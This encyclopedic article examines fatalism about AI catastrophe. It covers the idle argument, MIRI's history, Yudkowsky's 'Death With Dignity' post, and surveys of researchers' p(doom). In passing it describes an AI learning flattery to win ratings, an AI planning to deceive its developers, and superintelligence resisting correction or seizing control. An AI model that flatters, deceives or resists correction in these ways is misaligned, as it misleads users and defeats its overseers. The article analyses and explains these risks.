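# Fatalism in AI safety and its effects on the field

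## What is fatalism about AI, and how does it differ from pessimism?

Fatalism in AI safety is the belief that advanced artificial intelligence will bring about a catastrophe for humanity whatever anyone does to prevent it. AI safety is the field of research and advocacy that studies how powerful AI systems could cause severe harm and how people might prevent it. Pessimism is the belief that a bad outcome is likely. Unlike a fatalist, a pessimist can still think that the right action would greatly improve the odds. Opinion in the field about the risk varies widely. Spencer Kaplan, a Yale anthropologist who spent time among AI safety people in the San Francisco Bay Area, met some who considered a hostile AI takeover highly probable and others who would only admit the possibility, as he explained in TechTarget's undated article *Beyond AI doomerism*.

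An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Examples include an engineered virus that killed everyone, and a world in which people lived in comfort but AI systems made every important decision and nobody could take that power back. A war that killed a tenth of the population would be among the worst events in history, but it would not count because the survivors could rebuild.

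Superintelligence means AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. Chess programs have outplayed every human for years, but only at chess. A superintelligence would have that kind of lead in science, programming, military planning and persuasion.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. For example, a company might want accurate answers from an assistant and train it by rewarding the answers that users rate highly. Flattery also earns high ratings, so the assistant may learn to please users at the expense of accuracy, which would make it misaligned in a small way. The company can notice this and retrain it. The worry about superintelligence is that a system with the wrong goals could prevent its makers from noticing the problem or fixing it.

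The last term is p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Nobody can measure this probability, so the estimate is a judgment. It combines a forecast of how dangerous the technology is with a forecast of what people will do in response, and much of the confusion between pessimism and fatalism comes from combining the two.

### Three claims that travel together

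People who conclude that humanity is doomed may have any or all of these in mind:

- Catastrophe is certain, or nearly so.
- No available action changes the odds.
- Effort should therefore stop, or turn to something else.

They sound like steps in one thought, but each needs its own support. Take an imaginary researcher, Ana, whose p(doom) is 95%. She thinks catastrophe is certain if companies and governments carry on as they are, and that an international treaty against the most dangerous work would cut the chance to 50%. She gives such a treaty one chance in ten. Her total is then

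0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%.

Ana is extremely pessimistic, but she thinks a treaty would halve the danger, so she has every reason to campaign for one. If her campaign raised the chance of a treaty from 10% to 20%, her p(doom) would fall from 95% to 90%. Her 95% reflects a low opinion of politicians, not a belief that politics is irrelevant.

More generally, if p is p(doom) and q is the probability that people take some action, the chance of survival given that action can be as high as (1 − p)/q, up to a ceiling of 1. For Ana that is 0.05/0.1, or one half, so her example already uses the highest chance her estimate allows. The less likely the action, the more it could achieve without contradicting a very high p(doom). If p(doom) is exactly 100%, survival has no probability even in futures with a treaty, so no action that has some chance of happening could help. Any lower estimate, even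 99%, leaves room for an action to help.

Someone can also be optimistic about the outcome but fatalistic about effort, believing that nothing changes the odds. Imagine Ben, whose p(doom) is 5%. He thinks that everything depends on how hard alignment is, that it will very probably turn out to be easy, and that no amount of preparation will matter either way.

Even if people cannot change the final odds of catastrophe, it doesn't follow that they should stop trying, unless changing those odds was their only goal. A person might carry on to tell the public the truth, or to delay a catastrophe by ten years, which would be worth a great deal to everyone alive in those years. People also give up for reasons unrelated to futility, such as exhaustion or a better use for their talents.

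The word "available" is also ambiguous. A junior engineer may be right that nothing she can do changes the odds, while a head of government could change them considerably. It is easy to go from "I cannot change this" to "nobody can" without noticing that the second claim needs a further argument.

### Two things that might be inevitable

Race fatalism is the belief that nobody can stop or slow the building of ever stronger AI. A person can hold it without expecting disaster. For example, an engineer who assumes that somebody will build superintelligence may be confident that alignment will succeed, and may have chosen to work on alignment because stopping the race looked hopeless. Someone else may think that people could stop the race, but that catastrophe will follow if they don't.

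The two beliefs amount to full fatalism about catastrophe only if one also assumes that superintelligence will end in disaster no matter who builds it or how carefully. A critic can therefore argue from history and politics that governments and companies can restrain a technology, or argue on largely technical grounds that someone could align a superintelligence.

Race fatalism also comes in milder forms that are hard to disagree with. TechTarget, for example, wrote that "like it or not, AI seems to be here to stay". Hardly anyone would dispute that about existing AI products. It does not follow that companies will keep building stronger systems without limit, but a reader who accepts the first claim may also accept the second without noticing.

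### The idle argument

The argument that there is no point in acting because the outcome is settled is more than two thousand years old. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, Tim O'Keefe defines fatalism as the view that the future is inevitable and that we are powerless to shape it, which is close to what the word means in arguments about AI. The encyclopedia's *Fatalism* (2002) defines it more strictly, as the view that we are powerless to do anything other than what we actually do. AI fatalists seldom need the stricter definition, because they can accept that a government is free to sign or refuse a treaty and still hold that signing would make no difference.

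Ancient philosophers called the inference the idle argument, in Greek *argos logos*. The Roman statesman Cicero, in *De Fato* (On Fate, which he wrote after the death of Julius Caesar and which H. Rackham translated in 1942), gives it as follows:

1. If it is fated that you will recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is fated that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
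3. One or the other is fated.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero explains that philosophers called this the Idle Argument because anyone who obeyed it would do nothing at all in life. He also saw that it does not depend on fate, since the rest of the argument stays the same if "it is fated that you will recover" becomes "it has always been true that you will recover." The same argument can be made about AI: either AI will destroy humanity or it will not; if it will, safety research is wasted, and if it will not, safety research is unnecessary. This reasoning can be used to justify complacency as easily as despair, which is one reason to distrust it.

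Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, shared the Stoic view that everything happens by fate, so he answered by distinguishing simple outcomes from complex ones. A simple outcome happens whatever you do, while a complex outcome depends on other events, which are also fated. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, it does not follow that he will have him whether or not he sleeps with a woman. Similarly, if you are fated to recover because a doctor treats you, you are also fated to call the doctor. Philosophers now call such events co-fated.

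On this view, the mistake is in the first two premises. The fact that you will recover does not imply that you would have recovered regardless of what you did. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, O'Keefe gives the example of a cancer patient. Prior causes may have fixed both that he seeks treatment and that he recovers, but it can still be true that he would have died without the treatment.

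The current entry on fatalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy endorses Chrysippus's reply, but cautions that the failure of the idle argument does not prove that fatalism has no effect on deliberation, and that it remains unclear which step fails in the version that leaves fate out. Carneades, a sceptic of Plato's Academy, objected to the Stoic account of causation. He argued that if earlier causes bind all events into a single web, then nothing is in our power; but something is in our power, so not everything happens by fate. His objection bears on free will, and much less on whether doctors cure people, which is the question that matters for AI.

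Another Stoic image is of a dog tied to a cart. The dog can trot along willingly or be dragged, but it ends up in the same place. O'Keefe doubts Chrysippus meant that our decisions affect only how an outcome comes about, not what it is, but an AI fatalist does see humanity as being in the dog's position.

Chrysippus's reply removes one bad reason for despair but leaves room for a good one, because some outcomes really are simple, meaning that they happen whatever anyone does. O'Keefe's example is that a mortal being will die. Cicero's own example was that Socrates will die on a given day, which O'Keefe (2024), in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, calls "quite inapt" because the day depends on what Socrates does. So an AI fatalist has to show, with evidence about alignment and politics, that catastrophe is more like mortality than like a treatable illness. A high p(doom)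 is not enough to show this, since many treatable illnesses kill most of the people who catch them.

### Predictions that make themselves true, and predictions that prevent themselves

The idle argument is about whether to act when the outcome is taken as given, but beliefs about an outcome can also change it. The American sociologist Robert Merton named this effect in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which begins with a parable about a bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is flourishing, and a large part of its assets is liquid. One Wednesday its president notices factory workers queuing at the tellers' windows, although their payday is Saturday. A rumour has spread that the bank is insolvent. Depositors come for their money, their queues frighten other depositors, and the bank goes under, though it would have survived for many years if nobody had believed the rumour.

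Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that becomes true because it changes how people behave. He thought this happens only in human affairs, since predictions about Halley's comet do not alter its orbit. The prophet, he wrote, afterwards cites events as proof that he was right, which prolongs a "reign of error". In one of Merton's examples, which is close to the argument about AI, two nations believe that war between them is "inevitable". Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, the stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to produce the war.

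The sociologist Michael Biggs later narrowed the concept in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2011). He requires that a belief cause behaviour that makes it come true, so that a different belief would have led to a different outcome. At least some of the people involved must also wrongly think that their belief merely reflected the facts. British drivers keep to the left because they expect others to, but they know that this is the reason, so Biggs does not count this case as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

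The second condition matters for race fatalism. A company director who says "we must build it because our rivals will" may understand that her rivals reason the same way about her. If she does, her case is closer to driving on the left than to a bank run by Biggs's definition, and there is no mistake to correct that would end the race. It is still a self-fulfilling prophecy in the looser everyday sense of a prediction that causes the behaviour that makes it come true.

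Biggs also dropped the requirement that the belief be false at the outset and allowed it to be "false or arbitrary", because in many cases no settled fact exists beforehand that could make the belief false. Merton could stipulate that Millingville's bank was sound because he invented the example, but nobody has comparable knowledge of AI's prospects. Anyone who accuses pessimists of bringing on what they fear must therefore argue that the outcome would have been different if people had held different beliefs. Biggs concedes that this is hard to establish, since enemies sometimes attack because they were aggressive all along and banks sometimes fail because they were already insolvent.

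In a footnote, Merton named the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy the "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that changes behaviour so much that it fails to come true. For example, an engineer warns that a bridge will collapse, the owners close it for repairs, and it stands for another fifty years. Most people who warn about AI hope their warnings will work this way. But the disaster doesn't happen after a successful warning or a false alarm, so the engineer may look like a crank afterwards. The prediction also has to leave people something to do, because owners who believed the bridge would fall with or without repairs would have no reason to pay for them.

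### "Doomer"

Public debate tends to group all of these views under "AI doomerism". According to TechTarget, the term refers to a particularly extreme subset of people who worry about existential risk, and it is often used dismissively and sometimes as a self-description. Kaplan told the site that he had never heard anyone in AI safety call themselves a doomer. He was describing his own experience in one region, and at least a few people have adopted the word, but his account fits that of Brian Green, who directs technology ethics at a Santa Clara University centre. Green traced much of the usage to effective accelerationists, or e/accs, who want AI development to go as fast as possible. He said that using the word signals that you belong with them and that your target belongs to the other side.

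Doomerism also has critics who do not support accelerationism. Researchers in AI ethics, who focus on present harms such as racial bias, complain that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from people AI is already hurting. Jesse McCrosky, a data scientist at Mozilla, makes this complaint but thinks most of the fear is sincere.

People understandably refuse a label that their opponents use as an insult. The label is also inaccurate. It covers both the researcher with a p(doom) of 10% and Ana with her 95%, and it suggests that both have resigned themselves, although Ana may spend her evenings lobbying for a treaty. It even fits Eliezer Yudkowsky badly. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit, and is one of the most outspoken people given the label. In the 2022 post in which he called survival unattainable, he also told his readers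 to keep improving the odds.

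## How did the belief that catastrophe is unavoidable enter the AI safety field?

Yudkowsky was at first optimistic about superintelligence. On 27 July 2000, when he was twenty, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI, with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (Timelines, *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). MIRI (2024) recalled that the original aim was to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. The founders assumed that a machine more intelligent than any human would also be more moral.

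They did consider safety, since the mission they reported to the US tax authority was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. But in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky admitted that in 2001 he had regarded friendliness as a precaution and was still unsure whether a superintelligence could devote itself to something as pointless as making paperclips.

He changed his mind while working on a science-fiction story in which a physical effect, with no mind behind it, forced events towards a particular outcome. He already had two other examples of processes that push the future into a narrow range of possibilities, human intelligence and natural selection, and the third made him see what they had in common. Intelligence now looked to him like an engine that would steer towards whatever goal its builders gave it, good or bad. He concluded that an AI he had designed in 1997 would have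 wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into useless equipment, such as computers with no programs to run. He warned readers that he no longer trusted his memory of the order or even the years of these events, but MIRI dates its resulting shift to the alignment problem to around 2003.

This conclusion was frightening but not fatalistic, because it held that carelessly built superintelligence would be lethal but that people could work out how to build it carefully. MIRI spent the next decade trying to find people who would do that. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays on reasoning and AI, which led to LessWrong, an online forum that became the main meeting place for people with these concerns. In 2013 the institute took its present name and concentrated on the mathematics of alignment.

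Its leaders were already gloomy by most people's standards, although their estimates rose and fell. In 2014, before he ran MIRI, Soares thought there was only a 5% chance of building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI, according to a paraphrase in the *Financial Times*. He was then impressed at a conference in Puerto Rico by how cooperative and well informed some leading figures in AI were, and for a time he gave humanity a better than 10% chance. His estimate fell when politics worsened and he decided that those people understood less than he had thought.

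### The research plan fails, 2017–2020

Modern AI systems acquire their abilities through training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts a huge set of numbers until the system performs well. Nobody designs the result in detail, so nobody fully understands it. In 2017 MIRI began looking for a different way to build AI that would make a system's reasoning transparent from the start. It kept most of this work private.

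In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (December 2020), Soares reported that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. He also expected AI with general human abilities to arrive before work at that pace could finish, so he thought it better to drop the project and look for another.

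After this failure, MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most of the proposals from other researchers too. Still, the statement reads like a change of plans. Soares and others kept some hope in the theory, some staff tried to rescue the work, and the institute spent slightly more than $7.4 million that year. MIRI has since described the same moment more darkly, as the start of "chasing what scraps of hope remained".

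### The gloom becomes public, 2021

In September 2021 Yudkowsky held an online chat with anonymous invited guests, and MIRI published the log that November. One guest asked how he would reassign the field's researchers if he were dictator. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't know, that the situation was "incredibly grim", and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. The best he could suggest was to prepare for a "miracle", meaning any development that proved his picture of the world wrong in a helpful direction.

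His reasoning concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of mental work that people do:

1. The first group to build AGI will have a lead of between a few months and two years.
2. To prevent a disaster, that group would need an AGI powerful enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, and it would have to align that AGI first.
3. Aligning something so powerful will take longer than the lead lasts.
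4. So a less careful group will build an unaligned AGI, and everyone will die.

Yudkowsky called this a technical problem. A guest pointed out that it sounded as much like a failure of coordination, since humanity could simply not build the AI. Yudkowsky replied that he had written fiction about a world that shut down its computing industry, but that Earth would never do so. His pessimism therefore depended on a political forecast as well as a technical one, and the political forecast was close to the race fatalism described in the previous section.

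Another guest asked whether stirring up public fear might slow the research. Yudkowsky doubted it. He asked what good a delay of three months or two years would do if everyone died at the end, and he worried that frightened governments would decide they had to build AGI before their rivals did. When he claimed that public fear might also make it impossible to run a project that could take advantage of a breakthrough, the guest agreed that it might, but "not with near 100% chance". But within two years Yudkowsky was appealing to the public himself.

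Yudkowsky also added a preface after Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, warned him that gloom about cooperation can be self-fulfilling. He accepted the point and wrote that some leaders at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and its rival Anthropic would probably rather coordinate than destroy the world. He said his gloom was about what would happen once the technology had spread further. Even then, he thought, it would be better for the world to end a year later than immediately.

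A longer series of debates followed that autumn, and MIRI published the logs nearly unedited. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* lists among the participants Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Richard Ngo, who later went to OpenAI, and Paul Christiano, who led an alignment research group called ARC. They took the danger seriously but did not all share Yudkowsky's view of it. According to MIRI's summary, Christiano expected AI to grow steadily more capable and influential over decades as developers used more computing power, while Yudkowsky expected a breakthrough that would surprise everyone and soon lead to systems able to save or destroy the world. Ngo doubted that one of Yudkowsky's central concepts was very useful for prediction, and he was hopeful about training AI on limited tasks with human feedback. The last log, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022), appeared in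 March 2022.

These debates made pessimism prominent in the field but did not make it the consensus. One reader of the forum copy of *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* complained of a taboo on criticising MIRI and Yudkowsky too harshly. He called his comment a rant, and later apologised for its tone and framing. Another forum post, *What would we do if alignment were futile*, asked readers to suppose that Yudkowsky was right. It still did not accept that the problem was unsolvable, and began by considering a huge acceleration of alignment research.

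### "Death With Dignity", April 2022

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He opened by claiming that humanity would not solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard. Since survival was "unattainable", he wrote, people should aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

Yudkowsky explained his despair with an imaginary scene. Researchers at a leading laboratory find signs that their AI might be planning to deceive them. They tell the managers, who ask what can be done, but the researchers know of no way to build a system that wouldn't do this. The managers carry on, which leads to everyone's death. They aren't certain the warning is right, rivals are close behind, and they reason fatalistically that if the gloomy predictions are true, nobody can do anything about it anyway.

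Some sentences in the post are fatalistic if taken literally. Yudkowsky wrote that doubling the chance of survival would only take it "from 0% to 0%", and that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. But a chance that can double is not zero, so "0%" must mean a small number rounded down. He then defined dignity as an improvement in humanity's log odds of survival, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On that measure, an improvement counts even when the chance of survival is tiny.

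The rest of the post is a series of questions and answers. The first question is whether dying with dignity means accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight. Yudkowsky replied "Don't be ridiculous" and said that giving up would not improve the odds. He did say that he had worked hardest when he thought survival was about as likely as not, had burned himself out to some degree, and was now taking some time partly off and letting himself try a little less hard. In other answers he told readers not to pretend that a doubtful plan would work, lie to keep others calm, or run through the streets wailing. He argued that people who stayed honest about their situation would be better placed to use a miracle if one came. When asked whether enough dignity might mean that nobody dies at all, he answered "in principle, yes", but advised readers not to count on it.

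At the end of the post, an imaginary reader asks whether it is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers "why, of course", then calls the post a preview of what he might need to say if matters became desperate. When the reader asks which version to believe, he tells them to work out what is true.

Many readers could not tell what Yudkowsky meant, and a MIRI colleague posted a clarification that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed. The colleague explained that the title and the answer about April Fool's Day were the joke. The rest was an honest account of Yudkowsky's views and of a way of thinking that kept him motivated, although the "0%" was not literal. The colleague confirmed that much of MIRI's research leadership thought humanity's chances were very low. But he said that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, did not require its researchers to think in terms of dignity, and was open to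 becoming more optimistic if things improved.

The claim that everyone on the research team put the chance of success below 5% was also false. In a survey the colleague had run a year earlier, five researchers at MIRI, the organisation best known for despair, put the probability of failure at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. He acknowledged that five volunteers may not represent the team, but they disagreed considerably, and three of them gave humanity at least a 30% chance of success.

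The post drew more than 500 comments on LessWrong. One of the most prominent began with an obscenity and a refusal. The commenter said he would find it hard to describe his goal as dignity, whatever the odds, because that felt "tantamount to giving up", and he doubted that he would fight as hard for it. A second reader suggested replacing "dignity" with "heroism", saying it would be just as accurate and more inspiring. A third disliked the post so much that seeing others approve of it made them feel they were going crazy.

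Other readers reacted as Yudkowsky might have hoped. One wrote that the post had helped convince them that nobody knew what to do, and that they would now try to solve alignment themselves. Another was relieved to no longer have to believe that a plan was going to work. Even a MIRI colleague who defended the post said he wouldn't recommend its framing to everyone, because minds differ. Comments like these record how some committed readers felt in the days after reading the post, but not how many people it energised or discouraged.

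People often complained that Yudkowsky had announced an extreme conclusion without explaining how he had reached it. Some also felt he had left them "hung out to dry" by dismissing most alignment research without telling them what to do instead. In June 2022 he published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a numbered list of reasons to expect that AGI would kill everyone. The list gave his critics specific claims to dispute and became the standard statement of the pessimists' technical case.

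### From LessWrong to *TIME*, 2023

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Yudkowsky had mostly addressed people who already took the subject seriously. The release gave him a much larger audience. In February 2023 he appeared on *Bankless*, a podcast about cryptocurrency. In the *Full Transcript* of the interview, the host summarizes Yudkowsky's view as that superintelligence will almost certainly end humanity, and that stopping it will be "really hard, if not impossible". The host then promises to ask whether people can do anything about it. Many listeners were hearing the idea for the first time, and the introduction left unclear whether Yudkowsky thought catastrophe was unavoidable or only very likely.

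The next month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Yudkowsky responded in *TIME* with "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, which governments would enforce by treaty. His statement that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike attracted the most attention.

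This drastic proposal was the opposite of resignation. In 2021 Yudkowsky had dismissed a worldwide shutdown as something Earth would never do, and in 2023 he was asking for one. He had become more hopeful about how people would respond, although his technical forecast had not improved and several people at MIRI found GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March, more impressive than they had expected. According to MIRI, the article was *TIME*'s most visited page for a week, and he and his colleagues were surprised by how reasonably the public and policymakers reacted to the idea of extinction. Later that year the MIRI executive Malo Bourgon attended a US Senate forum on AI, where Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking the participants for their p(doom).

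In early 2024 MIRI announced that it would give priority to policy and communication over research. Its leaders thought their policy efforts "very unlikely to save us", but thought every other plan even less likely to succeed. They wrote that the situation still looked bleak, though a little less so than a year before. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported that hope in alignment research had fallen, while hope in an agreement between governments to halt the most advanced AI for a very long time had risen, relatively speaking.

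Not everyone who sympathised with MIRI agreed that technical hope had run out. A commenter on the 2024 announcement guessed that only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to the core problem, many of them with similar assumptions. The commenter argued that a field whose members share a mistaken assumption can look hopeless from the inside. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, spent decades looking for the ether, a substance they believed light travelled through, until Einstein showed that they didn't need it. The example shows that sudden progress is possible, but not that it is likely to come in time. The commenter also argued that a "miasma of generalized hopelessness" might discourage the newcomers who could correct such a mistake.

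### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025

In the summer of 2025, *The Atlantic* published *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), which reported that people in the industry who warned of an apocalypse had become more panicked and harder to dismiss. A month later, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which set out their case for general readers and reached the *New York Times* bestseller list.

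The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional, though it sounds like a prophecy. They claim that if any company or country builds superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. This does not imply that someone will build it. One of the last chapters, "Shut It Down", proposes that governments agree to halt the work and monitor large collections of the chips it requires. The final chapter is titled "Where There's Life, There's Hope".

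In the previous section's terms, the book is close to fatalistic about what happens after superintelligence exists, but not at all fatalistic about whether it will exist. Its message is almost wholly discouraging for a laboratory engineer who hopes to make the technology safe, but it implies that voters and ministers can still help prevent superintelligence from being built.

Some reviewers who thought AI dangerous still doubted that catastrophe was so certain. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considered the first two parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best available introduction to the risk for a general audience, and said he would happily recommend it. But he was not persuaded by its thesis, and thought that they had failed to address crucial counterarguments and that their recommendations were poor. The philosopher William MacAskill, who also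 regards an AI takeover as a serious risk, found the argument for near-certain extinction unconvincing. *New Scientist* rejected the alarm altogether, under a headline that said AI was not going to kill everyone.

Shlegeris and MacAskill disagreed with the book about how likely disaster is once superintelligence exists, which affects what to do now. Making developers more careful helps a lot if careful developers have a reasonable chance of success. If they have almost none, a halt is the only policy that helps much. So two people can both be very worried about AI and still consider each other's plans a waste of time.

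Yudkowsky founded MIRI to speed up the creation of superintelligence, but MIRI now puts what hope it has in persuading governments to forbid the technology. MIRI writes on its page about itself that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency", that researchers are not on track to solve alignment before companies build smarter-than-human AI, and that the default outcome is human extinction. In its view, the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until someone has solved alignment.

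## How pessimistic are AI safety researchers, and why do their views cluster?

Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic than most people who work on AI safety. In surveys of the field, estimates of the risk from AI have ranged from about 2% to 98%, with a median of 20% or 30%. AI researchers in general, most of whom do not work on safety, tend to give lower figures. All of these figures depend on who was asked, what the question was, and when.

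### Surveys of safety researchers

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who studied the long-term risks of AI, at organisations that included OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI. He published the 44 replies in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021). He first asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical safety research. He then asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the averages were about 30% and 40%. One person answered about 2% to both questions, and another answered 98% and 96%.

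The five MIRI answers in the previous section came from this survey. The lowest, 66%, was more than twice the median for the whole group, so MIRI's respondents were outliers even among people who study the danger professionally. Bensinger's wording covers more than extinction. A pleasant future that fell far short of the best possible one could count, and one respondent tried to give a number midway between that reading and outright destruction. Many others called their numbers uncertain or unstable. Bensinger also warned that people's views may have affected whether they replied.

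In 2024 AE Studio, a technology company that does some alignment research, surveyed about 125 people who had funding to work on alignment and described the results in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. Respondents rated their agreement with statements and did not give probabilities. They generally disagreed that current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrives, but they were hopeful, or at least not pessimistic, about making significant progress by then. These views are compatible because significant progress may not be enough to solve alignment in time. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development.

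AE Studio favours approaches that other researchers neglect, and it used the first result to argue for them. It also recruited respondents through posts on LessWrong and on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good. Its sample therefore probably overrepresents readers of those sites.

Several current and former safety researchers at leading AI laboratories publicly estimated the risk in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the *Los Angeles Times* in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. Irving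 and Nanda gave these estimates in video interviews recorded by the non-profit Palisade Research, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Paul Christiano, who had expected steadier progress than Yudkowsky did in their 2021 debates, now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term (Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

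These statements show that alarm reaches well into the companies, but they are weak evidence of what the average employee thinks. Palisade acknowledged that its interviewees were not representative. It found them through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and members of safety teams were overrepresented.

### Surveys of AI researchers in general

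AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, analyses the predictions it collected from 2,778 of them in October 2023. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the average to 16.2%.

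AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site, reported the results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the same question, the median answer was now 10% and the average 18.3%. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

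The doubling of the median probably exaggerates the change. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few people change their answers. The average rose by just two percentage points. The answers also predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. AI Impacts thinks its sample underrepresents staff of the leading companies, because those companies now publish less in the places where it looked for names.

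High estimates did not lead to agreement about what to do. When AI Impacts asked which speed of development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster, 34% chose slower, and 29% chose the current speed. They agreed much more about safety research, with 72% wanting more of it.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading it. He argued that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that asking them this way promotes the idea of an existential threat (Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underrate the method, and that her own terse write-up of the 2022 survey might be partly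 to blame. Dietterich has a point about what the answers mean, since a person who has never thought about extinction may still write down 5% when a form asks for a number. A separate study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns, and only 3% named existential risk as their main one, as Portfolio noted. The two results don't contradict each other, because people can think a disaster has a one in ten chance and still worry more about something else from day to day.

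Later polls are smaller. The website Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in early October 2026, and Playtech summarised the results in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Nearly half, 48.5%, expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run, while 9.7% expected an extremely negative one. However, 30.4% thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% thought it somewhat plausible. Many researchers evidently expect AI to turn out well but still think it could pose a major risk.

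Forecasters have given lower figures. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs prediction tournaments, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction this century near 3%, according to IDM in *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The question excluded a permanent loss of control without extinction, so the figure should be lower than the AI Impacts one even if both groups had the same expectations. The institute's newer expert panel has forecast the speed of AI progress and more specific harms. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for example, experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies would slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress is rapid.

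### How many of them are fatalists?

None of these surveys asked whether people could still do anything to prevent a catastrophe, so nobody can read the share of fatalists directly off the results. The AI Impacts figures do allow a ceiling. A strict fatalist about catastrophe would have to answer 100%. Let x be the share of respondents who did so. The rest of the top 26% gave at least 25%, and the next 25% gave at least 10%. Since the combined average was 18.2%,

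x + 0.25 × (0.26 − x) + 0.10 × 0.25 ≤ 0.182,

which means that x cannot be more than about 12%. The true share must be far smaller, because the ceiling assumes that everyone else gave the lowest answer possible and that nearly half the sample answered zero. Counting everyone at 95% or above would raise it only to 13%.

Bensinger's survey offers better evidence on whether pessimists think alignment is impossible, though he did not design it for that purpose. His first question compared our world with one that makes a gigantic effort on safety, in which ten thousand top researchers get the equivalent of 200 years to work before AGI arrives. Someone who thought alignment impossible would expect even this effort to fail, and so would give a low answer to the first question and a high answer to the second, which asked about AI systems going wrong. The most pessimistic respondent gave 98% and 96%.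 That person was nearly sure both that humanity would lose most of what it could have had and that enough research would have prevented this.

Some respondents did show the gap. One answered 20% and 90%, but explained that success would also require a major effort in many areas besides technical research. Another answered 26% and 66% and gave several reasons, including that solving alignment might be impossible. This person treated the idea that nothing would work as one possibility among several, and most pessimists who have such thoughts may do the same. Still, the world doesn't have ten thousand researchers and 200 years to spare, and a person could believe that such an effort would succeed while despairing of anything governments might really do.

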